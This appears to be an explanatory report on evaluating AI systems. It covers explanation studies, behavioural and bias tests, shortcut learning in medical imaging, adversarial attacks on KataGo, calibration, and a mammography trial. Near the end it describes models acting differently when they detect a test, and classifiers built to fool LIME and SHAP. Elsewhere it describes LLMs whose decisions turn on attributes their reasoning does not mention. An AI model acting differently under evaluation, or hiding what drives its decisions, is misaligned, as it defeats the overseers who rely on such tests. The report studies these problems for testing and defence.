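On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words supporting that answer highlighted. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. They made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the model's chosen answer raised accuracy when that answer was right and lowered it when it was wrong. The book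 reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the model's mistakes there without help.

The LSAT arguments show one way this can happen. If every answer comes with a good argument, readers can learn little from the argument's quality about whether the answer is right. Bansal and colleagues also tried giving arguments for two answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve, since they still had to work out which answers were wrong. On the beer reviews, 53% of people found the researcher's highlights useful, compared with 38% for LIME's, but they did not make significantly better decisions with the researcher's highlights.

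Language models can now write a fluent argument for almost any prediction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Each person judged 20 cases with help from GPT-4o's predictions. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

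People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. The effect was weaker for persuasive explanations and seemed to fade for extremely persuasive ones, which may have put readers off. Accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups. In a follow-up analysis, acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones. People also took longer to decide after an extremely persuasive explanation, even though the researchers started timing only once the full text had appeared.

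Marusich and colleagues note that their result agrees with a 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations based on features or rules often do not improve decisions more than the prediction alone does. A larger meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. However, they did better than people alone, and they did better than either alone when people working alone were more accurate than the AI. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference to how well the combinations did.

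### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Most of these participants were not experts in the task, and experts might be harder to mislead. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

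For six of the patients, the clinicians also saw a model's predictions. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the predictions with image-based explanations that highlighted parts of the chest X-ray, and 231 to see the predictions alone.

Without any model, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The explanations may have prevented a little of the harm from the biased model, but that 2.2-point difference could be due to chance.

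A highlighted region does not show what in that region supports the diagnosis, as in Adebayo and colleagues' tests of attribution maps. A clinician who sees a highlight outside the lungs has some reason to be suspicious, but may also assume the model has detected something a person would miss. The study used written cases, so it can't show how often clinicians would catch such errors at the bedside, where they could order another test.

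### Separating the prediction from its explanation

People usually see a prediction and its explanation together, so it is hard to tell which one changed their minds. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed them one at a time to 27 students solving visual puzzles in which the missing panel has to complete a pattern. The students answered, saw the model's answer and could revise theirs, then saw an explanation and could revise again. The explanation was either a heatmap or a few lines written by a language model.

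| | Before any help | After the prediction | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The prediction made people more accurate, but only the explanation made them more confident, and it did not improve their accuracy. With only 27 participants, the study could have missed a small gain in accuracy, but a second experiment with 100 students found the same pattern. Students who worked alone solved 25% of the puzzles, and those who saw a prediction solved 54% to 61%. Adding an explanation, a heatmap or the model's probabilities to the prediction made no significant difference.

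The same researchers then gave 80 students ten hard LSAT questions, and here explanations made a large difference. They chose questions of which the model, ChatGPT-5, had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. Some students saw only its answers, while others also saw its explanations, its probabilities or the expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues' study:

| Help with LSAT questions | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
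|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the model's own explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. They were the only group to do better than the model, which was right 60% of the time. Explanations are supposed to help in both ways, but Bansal and colleagues had not found this when they looked for it on similar questions.

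However, each group had only 20 students, and even the best group failed to correct more than half of the model's errors. Cohen and colleagues also give identical test statistics for accuracy and for error correction, and one of the two is probably a mistake. They suggest that a written argument is easy to compare with a written question, whereas readers must translate a written account of a visual puzzle back into shapes. But the two experiments also used different models and different explanations, so the format may not be the reason.

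### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) gives a general account of when explanations work. A person who receives advice can do the task alone, check the advice, or accept it without checking. Accepting takes no effort, so people will check only if checking is easy enough or a right answer is valuable enough. In many earlier experiments, checking an explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, someone who has to read a passage to verify an argument about it could answer the question about the passage directly with similar effort.

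The experiment used mazes with four possible exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted a path to the suggested exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. Solving a large maze takes much longer than checking whether a highlighted path crosses a wall.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, highlighted paths made no clear difference on small or medium mazes. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), they reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. A second experiment replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right". These contained the same information but were laborious to follow, and people relied on wrong suggestions about as much as they did with no explanation.

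The researchers then made errors even easier to see by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in this condition accepted a wrong suggestion. The sample is too small to establish that overreliance disappears, but it suggests that people rarely accept an answer they can see is wrong.

In a fourth experiment, people also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward for a correct answer was higher. The 114 participants earned one cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. If one suggestion in five is wrong and checking always leads to the right answer, checking a maze adds an average of 0.2 cents to a person's earnings at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher one.

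A final experiment measured how much people valued the explanations by offering them less money for a maze with an explanation than for one without. They gave up more money for an explanation on medium mazes than on small ones, and more for a highlighted path than for written directions. This supports the idea that people weigh effort against reward. A simple tendency to trust anything with an explanation would not predict these differences.

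Designers can also make it harder to accept a system's advice, for example by making people wait to see it. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overreliance, but people also accepted fewer right answers. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

### What a reader can verify

These results suggest that an explanation helps when readers can verify it. The explanation has to include something that would look different if the output were wrong, and checking that has to take less effort than doing the task. The highlighted maze paths met both requirements by design. If the AI had drawn a plausible path to the wrong exit without crossing a wall, the same highlighting could have misled people.

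An explanation can let readers verify an answer without being faithful to how the system reached it. A path through a maze that leads from the start to an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, even if the system picked the exit by some other method and drew the path afterwards. A faithful attribution, however, may correctly report that a patient's age influenced a diagnosis and still leave the reader unable to tell whether the patient has pneumonia.

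Predictions about the future are especially hard to verify. GPT-4o could point out that a student studied for five hours a week and had never failed a class, and a reader could confirm both facts in the table and still not know whether the student would pass. This is consistent with the lack of benefit in Marusich and colleagues' experiment, where the explanations gave reasons for the prediction but did not let readers verify it.

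The account explains some of the other results less securely. Vasconcelos and colleagues think Bansal and colleagues found no benefit because the reviews were too easy and the LSAT explanations too hard to follow. The large gain on LSAT questions in Cohen and colleagues' study fits this view, since students rated the model's explanations as clearer than the expert ones. But neither study measured how much effort it took to check an explanation. Without that measurement, researchers can too readily decide afterwards that a successful explanation took little effort to check and an unsuccessful one took more.

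The mazes were also a low-stakes game with a definite answer, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices. A loan officer has more to lose from a mistake but may be able to check very little. If the system gives the applicant's debt as the reason for a refusal, the officer can confirm the amount, but not whether an applicant with that much debt would fail to repay.

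## Testing behaviour with altered and hostile inputs

A bank that can't verify an individual loan refusal can still learn something about the model that made it by changing one detail in each of thousands of applications and seeing how often the model's decision changes. This is a behavioural test, a check that uses only inputs and outputs, so outsiders can run one on any system that accepts their queries.

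A behavioural test is designed like an ordinary experiment. The tester changes one thing in the input, holds the rest fixed and compares the outputs. A counterfactual explanation concerns a decision about one person, whereas a behavioural test uses many cases to try to answer a question about the model, such as whether it treats foreign names differently.

### Three types of test

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language systems. It borrows software engineers' practice of testing a program without looking at its code. The tester lists abilities the system needs, such as handling negation, names, typing errors or the order of events, and writes up to three types of test for each.

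A minimum functionality test consists of simple cases with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Ribeiro and colleagues applied all three to commercial programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative. These are examples for Google's program, as it was in 2019:

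| Type of test | Example | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I didn't love the food" should count as negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | Changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in a message to an airline should not change the verdict | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Adding "You are lame." to a message should not make the verdict more positive | 34.6% |

Only the first type needs someone to supply the right answers. The other two compare the model's outputs with one another, so a company can run them on any messages it has. Templates make tests of the first type quicker to write. A program can combine ten ways to negate a sentence, ten verbs and twenty things to like or dislike into 2,000 test sentences.

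These failure rates are out of date, since language models have changed greatly since 2019. The more lasting result is that a model with a good average score can still fail almost every case of a particular kind. BERT, a widely used model of the time, was 91.1% accurate on a benchmark for judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Yet it failed 98% of pairs that differed only in "before" and "after", treating "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" as duplicates. The benchmark presumably contained too few such pairs to affect the score.

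A team responsible for a commercial program used CheckList and found new faults, although they had already tested the program extensively and customers were using it. In a second study, people with CheckList found almost three times as many faults as people without it.

An invariance test can show that a detail of the input affects the output, but the tester has to decide whether it should. A city's name is irrelevant to whether a complaint is negative, but an address may be a legitimate reason to change the price of home insurance.

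### Influences that models do not mention

Tests written by hand find only the faults that someone thinks of. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate possible faults. The researchers looked for attributes that affect a model's decisions but do not appear as reasons in its chain of thought. They call any such systematic effect a bias, whether or not it is unfair.

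The procedure sorts the inputs, such as loan applications, into ten groups of similar texts and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications, without the decisions of the model under test, and proposes attributes that might affect a decision, such as the applicant's sex or the tone of the writing. It also writes instructions for adding and removing each attribute. The procedure uses these instructions to produce two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without. Another language model rejects attributes whose versions also differ in other ways.

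The model under test then decides on both versions. If it makes the same decision twice, the pair provides no evidence of an effect. In the other pairs, the decision flips. Some flips happen by chance, because a language model picks its words partly at random, but chance flips should go in each direction equally often. McNemar's test measures how far the flips depart from an even split:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

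Here b is the number of pairs in which the model approved only the version with the attribute, and c is the number in which it approved only the version without it.

With 60 flips one way and 30 the other, the statistic is 30²/90 = 10. If the attribute had no effect, a value at least this high would occur only about 0.2% of the time. With 600 flips one way and 570 the other, the difference would still be 30, but the statistic would be 900/1,170, or about 0.77. A value at least that high would occur 38% of the time by chance.

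The statistic measures the evidence for an effect rather than its size. Arcuschin and colleagues measure the size by subtracting one approval rate from the other. If the 60 and 30 flips came from 1,000 applications, the effect is 3 percentage points.

Testing many attributes raises the risk of a false alarm. If 50 attributes have no effect and each independent test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 92%. The procedure therefore uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of attributes. The example's p-value is below the limit for 20 attributes (0.0025) but not for 50 (0.001).

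The procedure starts with 200 applications and doubles the number at each stage. It drops attributes that have almost no chance of passing and can accept an effect early if the evidence is very strong. This cuts the number of queries by about a third.

A language model also reads the reasoning behind the flipped decisions and judges whether it cites the attribute as a reason. The procedure drops the attribute if the reasoning cites it in more than 30% of the flipped pairs. In the example, it would keep an attribute cited in 27 of the 90 pairs and drop one cited in 28. Repeating that an applicant is a woman doesn't count as citing her sex, but calling her sex irrelevant does.

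Arcuschin and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, judge 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants with a majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it reasoned that the applicant's debts were an insurmountable problem in one version and that good credit outweighed them in the other.

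The unmentioned effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Those involving sex all favoured women, and those involving race or ethnicity all favoured minority groups. The procedure also found effects that earlier researchers had not tested for. For example, two of Google's Gemma 3 models approved more loans when the application used formal language.

The procedure found few unmentioned effects in Grok 4.1 Fast, partly because the model's responses mention so much. Its ordinary responses cited one attribute related to race 67.5% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Sometimes they only called the attribute irrelevant, but this still counted as a mention, so the procedure may have missed real effects. An attribute may therefore have influenced a model even if the model isn't on the list of biases.

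As a check, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour particular attributes, in 40 different ways. The procedure detected 85% of these planted preferences and got the direction right each time. Nobody knows how many natural preferences it misses, because it tests only the attributes that the language model proposes.

The altered applications are the weakest part of the method. In one version of the pair about religion, the applicant was named Miguel Garcia and belonged to a Hindu organisation, an unusual combination that could itself affect the decision. Some versions signalled sex by changing "Neil" to "Neila", which also replaces a common name with a rare one. The quality check removed 42% of the proposed attributes, but its ratings were within one point of people's ratings only 80% of the time, so some flawed pairs probably remained. The effect sizes are also uncertain,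 since a third of the 95% confidence intervals include zero. Flawed pairs are unlikely to explain all the results, which were similar across models and tasks, but this similarity doesn't show exactly what the models responded to.

### Scoring every one-token answer

When there are few enough possible inputs, a tester can try them all instead of guessing which ones matter. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models this way. They used a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. This took about 128,000 scores for a model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Gemma 2.

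All ten models had the same purpose, and nine were in the top twenty of a public ranking. Their orderings of the tokens were positively correlated but differed greatly. Of two models from the same developer, one gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest mostly to slurs and words for violence. The other gave its highest scores to "freedom" and "life", and its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code.

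Both models also gave very low scores to some words for groups of people. In the second, "homosexuals" ranked second to last. Nearly all the other tokens were also strange answers to the question, including fragments of code that scored higher. Christian and colleagues think the model learns to penalise such words themselves because they appear unusually often in answers that people reject during training, such as hateful ones.

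Two reward models with similar ranks could push a language model towards different values during training. The orderings also depended on which language model a reward model had started from, even after the researchers controlled for its rank. This estimate is rough because it is based on only ten models, but it suggests that a reward model keeps some preferences that did not come from its training on human judgements.

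The wording of the question also affected the scores. They generally distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones when the question asked for the best thing ever, and on average the reverse was true when it asked for the worst. People who provide training data usually choose the better of two answers, so Christian and colleagues suspect that reward models may be less sensitive to differences between harmful texts. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After adjusting for how positive each word was, the researchers found this in eight of the ten models when the question asked for the worst thing and in five when it asked for the best.

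The scan is complete only for one-token answers to these questions. A model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has over 16 billion possible two-token answers, so for longer answers the researchers had to search for high and low scores without scoring every answer.

### Shortcuts in X-rays

A tester who suspects that a network relies on a shortcut in an image has to know what to change. Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. Their positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays taken from scientific publications and websites, and their negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections could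 therefore help a network predict the label.

The networks did well on new images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Performance also dropped with simpler networks, and in a test that counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. This makes it less likely that the loss came from an overly complex network or from patients whose X-rays looked normal.

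Attribution maps often highlighted the laterality marker, a letter on the X-ray that indicates the patient's left or right side. Its style differed between the positive and negative collections. To test whether the marker affected the network's output, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose when an X-ray received a marker typical of the positive collection, and fell when it received one typical of the negative collection. Swapping random patches of the same size had less effect. Moving the patient's collarbones to the top edge of the picture also raised the odds, although their position in the picture has nothing to do with the disease.

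Testing a model at a second hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. In these collections, differences in patients' positions partly carried over from one dataset to the other. Networks can recognise sex in X-rays, so sex could be another shortcut if more men than women tested positive at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of disease. They measured the half of the performance that was lost on the Spanish data, but not how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts.

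*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested the datasets themselves, using networks to detect differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative X-rays. Both differences appeared in COVIDx, an early open dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but neither appeared in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. A dataset without these two shortcuts can still contain others. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically usable models that a review found a year into the pandemic, and notes that adding more data does not necessarily help.

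### A cue that could not be isolated

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) studied a cue that nobody could identify, unlike the laterality marker, which was small, visible and easy to swap. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task that radiologists generally consider almost impossible.

They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient from a group than to a randomly chosen patient outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The networks also did well on chest X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data.

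The researchers then tested possible explanations. For some, they checked how well race could be predicted from the suspected cue without the image. For others, they altered the image:

| What the model received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index only | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| X-rays with the brightness of bone removed | 0.95 to 0.96 (Black patients) |
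| X-rays with added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| X-rays with the regions highlighted by attribution maps covered | 0.67 or more |

They also trained networks on filtered X-rays. A low-pass filter removes fine texture and keeps broad shapes, while a high-pass filter does the opposite. If the cue had been only in the texture or only in the shapes, one of the filters should have removed it. But performance stayed high until the low-pass filter had badly blurred the image, and with the high-pass filter it stayed high even when no anatomy was recognisable. The researchers could no longer tell that some of these pictures were X-rays, according to *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study.

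Covering parts of the image did not isolate the cue either. The preprint divides each X-ray into nine squares. With any one square removed, the AUC for white patients against all others stayed at 0.90 or 0.91. With only one square left, the AUC was 0.87 or 0.88 for squares in the top row, 0.81 or 0.82 for the middle row and 0.60 to 0.75 for the bottom row. The information was therefore spread across the image, though not evenly.

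A tester can't find a cue that appears in several places by removing one part of the image at a time, because the network can use the remaining copies. The tester could keep removing parts until performance collapses, but by then the image may also have lost the information needed for diagnosis.

The cue may lie in the patients' bodies or in how hospitals take and process the images. Networks trained on images from one machine or one hospital still recognised race, so differences between machines or hospitals can't be the whole explanation. But staff can use different settings for different patients on the same machine. According to the preprint, scanner settings and technicians' habits are possible causes but are not enough by themselves. When the researchers tested the networks on digitised copies of X-rays, performance fell but remained better than guessing. This doesn't settle the question,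 because copying also lowers image quality.

Networks recognise race better in some kinds of image than in others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks accurately predicted age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including videos from other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and generalised poorly. The networks seemed to predict race from other known differences between the patient groups. It is therefore worth testing whether networks do the same with X-rays, although the confounders measured in Gichoya and colleagues' study explained little.

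A diagnostic model that can recognise race doesn't necessarily use race to make its diagnoses. In the preprint, a network trained to detect disease was frozen and given a new last layer, which was trained to predict race. The AUC was between 0.80 and 0.86, so the network's activations contained information about race. If that information affected the diagnoses, a radiologist looking at the same X-ray could not tell.

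### Training an opponent to find failures

The tests so far vary something the tester has chosen, such as a word, an attribute or part of an image. A computer can also search for failures without being told what to vary. Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by training programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

KataGo learned by playing against itself and, like AlphaGo, combines a network with a search. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues had a new program, the attacker, play against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. The attacker learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked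 ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could run the network on any position but had no access to the weights.

The first attacker exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

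The researchers trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. The attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games when the patched program played without search. It also won 95.7% of 1,052 games when the patched program used 4,096 visits, a setting that makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games against the unpatched program with ten million visits, which takes KataGo more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

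The attacker loses to amateur Go players, but people can learn its method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents had hidden this weakness. A program that trains against itself learns mainly from positions that its own play produces. If large rings rarely decide those games, misjudging them seldom changes the result, so training does little to correct the error. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

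KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning gave no useful warning. The estimate was typically over 99% for most of the game, and often did not predict a loss until one move before the capture.

### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It did so with a slightly different ring.

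Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether stronger defences would work. They first attacked newer versions of KataGo, which had trained on more of these positions. They then ran nine rounds in which they trained the defender against the latest attacker and trained the attacker against the improved defender. The table combines their results with figures from two pages on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go* and *Iterated adversarial training*:

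| Defender | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
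| After nine rounds | Ring from a separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

Each defence worked against the attacks it had trained on. The ninth-round defender, for example, beat all the earlier attackers. It still lost to a separately trained attacker that had used less than 5% as much computing power, although more search almost eliminated those losses. The final-round attacker remained dangerous even against a great deal of search.

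People find the rings so similar that anyone who can defend against one can defend against the others, but the defenders apparently learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general idea. In the gift attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason and then couldn't recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions.

The third defence was a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but it also lost to the ring attack. *Beyond the Board*, another account of this work, reports that after further training the attacker could win even when this program used enough search to be superhuman. This suggests that the convolutional design did not cause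 the weakness. Tseng and colleagues now suspect training by self-play, but they haven't tested a strong program trained in another way.

These results date from 2024, so they don't show how well later versions of KataGo resist such attacks. It is also uncertain how far they apply outside Go. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But Tseng and colleagues point out that it should be easy to build a robust system for Go, because the program is already much better than people and an attacker can only make legal moves (someone attacking a language model can type almost anything).

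### What a passed test leaves open

The patched KataGo won all 1,000 games against the passing attack. If an attacker wins each game with probability p, the chance that it wins none of n games is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For 1,000 games, this falls below 5% once p is above about 0.3%. A tester can therefore be fairly confident that the passing attack wins no more than three games in a thousand. But the calculation applies only to further games of the same kind. When the same patched program played without search, the ring attack beat it every time.

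How realistic the inputs must be depends on the purpose of the test. Someone attacking a Go program can use positions that no sensible player would reach, because anyone who wants to beat the program can do the same. A bank that wants to know how its model treats ordinary applicants needs altered applications that a real person might submit, because it may learn little about that from the model's output for an impossible applicant.

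A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Slack and colleagues designed classifiers to do this in order to fool LIME and SHAP. Language models may do it without anyone intending it, and Claude Opus 4.6's activations sometimes suggested that it had detected a test when there was no mention of one in its reasoning. Comparing a model's responses to paired inputs gives little protection against this. A model that detects a test for racial bias could pass by treating both versions of an input alike, even if it would treat them differently outside the test.

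Testers can make a test harder for a model to recognise by altering real applications instead of inventing them. They can also study decisions the model made in ordinary use, when it wasn't being tested. But real applicants rarely differ in only one respect, so these records can't isolate the effect of a single attribute as cleanly as a pair of applications altered to differ only in that attribute.

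## Checking outputs against outcomes, or against each other

Records of real decisions can be used to measure how often a model is right, as long as someone later learns the truth. A bank finds out which borrowers repaid, and a hospital finds out which patients were ill. They can compare these outcomes with the model's outputs without knowing how the model produced those outputs. No outcome is available today for checking a moral verdict or a forecast for 2050, so people can only compare such outputs with one another or have a second system argue against them.

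### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right, as the weather forecasters' confidence did. To check a model, a tester sorts past cases by the model's confidence and counts the outcomes in each group. Suppose a model estimated 1,000 borrowers' chances of repaying:

| Stated chance of repaying | Borrowers | Repaid | Share who repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
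| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 60% | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The model is overconfident by 5 percentage points in the first group and by 10 in the other two. The bank could correct for this by reading 95% as 90%, 80% as 70% and 60% as 50%, but it would have to test the correction on new borrowers.

A calibrated model can still be useless. Altogether, 800 of the 1,000 borrowers repaid, so a model that gave everyone an 80% chance would be perfectly calibrated and couldn't help the bank choose between applicants. The Brier score takes account of both problems. It is the average of

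(p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The model that always answers 80% scores 0.16. The model in the table scores 0.1475 as it stands and 0.142 after the correction, so even the overconfident version is more informative.

Some outcomes are never recorded, as with the job candidates whom managers reject. A court that jails a suspect can't learn whether he would have reoffended if released. Errors can also cancel out in an average, for example if a model is overconfident about young borrowers and underconfident about older ones.

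### Passing uncertain cases to a person

A model that abstains leaves the cases it is unsure about to someone else. Its coverage is the share of cases it decides. In the loan example, the model predicts repayment for every borrower, since all the stated chances are above 50%. Raising the confidence it needs before it decides lowers both its coverage and its error rate:

| Confidence needed to decide | Coverage | Errors among decided cases |
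|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 20% |
| 80% | 90% | 16.7% |
| 95% | 60% | 10% |

With the strictest rule, a loan officer has to decide the remaining 400 cases. The model would have been wrong on 140 of them, or 35%, so abstaining reduces total errors only if the officer gets fewer than 140 wrong. Abstaining also works only if the model is less confident where it is more likely to be wrong. For example, a rule based on KataGo's confidence would not have detected the ring attack.

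The same trade-off arises when software sorts mammograms before a radiologist sees them. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes a study by Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues in which software ruled out the examinations it rated least likely to show cancer. A low threshold cut the radiologists' workload by 17% but ruled out 1% of the examinations with cancer. A higher threshold would save more work and miss more cancers. Outcomes can show how many more cancers would be missed, but someone still has to decide how many are acceptable.

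### How much a clean record proves

A perfect record on 300 independent cases is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1%, by the same calculation as for the patched KataGo's 1,000 wins. A single error would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

If a model makes no errors in the cases checked, then as a rule of thumb the upper limit on its error rate, at 95% confidence, is 3 divided by the number of cases. Showing that a model errs less than once in 10,000 cases therefore takes about 30,000 cases without an error. The rule holds only if the cases don't share a cause of error, as X-rays from one machine might.

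### The MASAI mammography trial

Breast cancer is rare among women who attend screening, so researchers need very large groups to tell whether software affects how many cancers are missed. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or AI-supported screening. Nineteen were later excluded.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes two groups. In the standard screening group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software first scored every examination for risk, then one radiologist read those with low or intermediate risk and two read those with high risk. The software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

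A positive result can be checked within weeks by further tests, but finding a mistaken all-clear takes much longer. The trial therefore counted interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening had missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported this main result in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The detection and workload figures come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*:

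| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The rate of interval cancers with AI support was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI support non-inferior if it raised the rate by no more than 20%. The upper end of the interval, an 18% increase, was just inside that margin, so the trial showed that AI support was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better. The ASCO Post's headline, *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, overstates this result.

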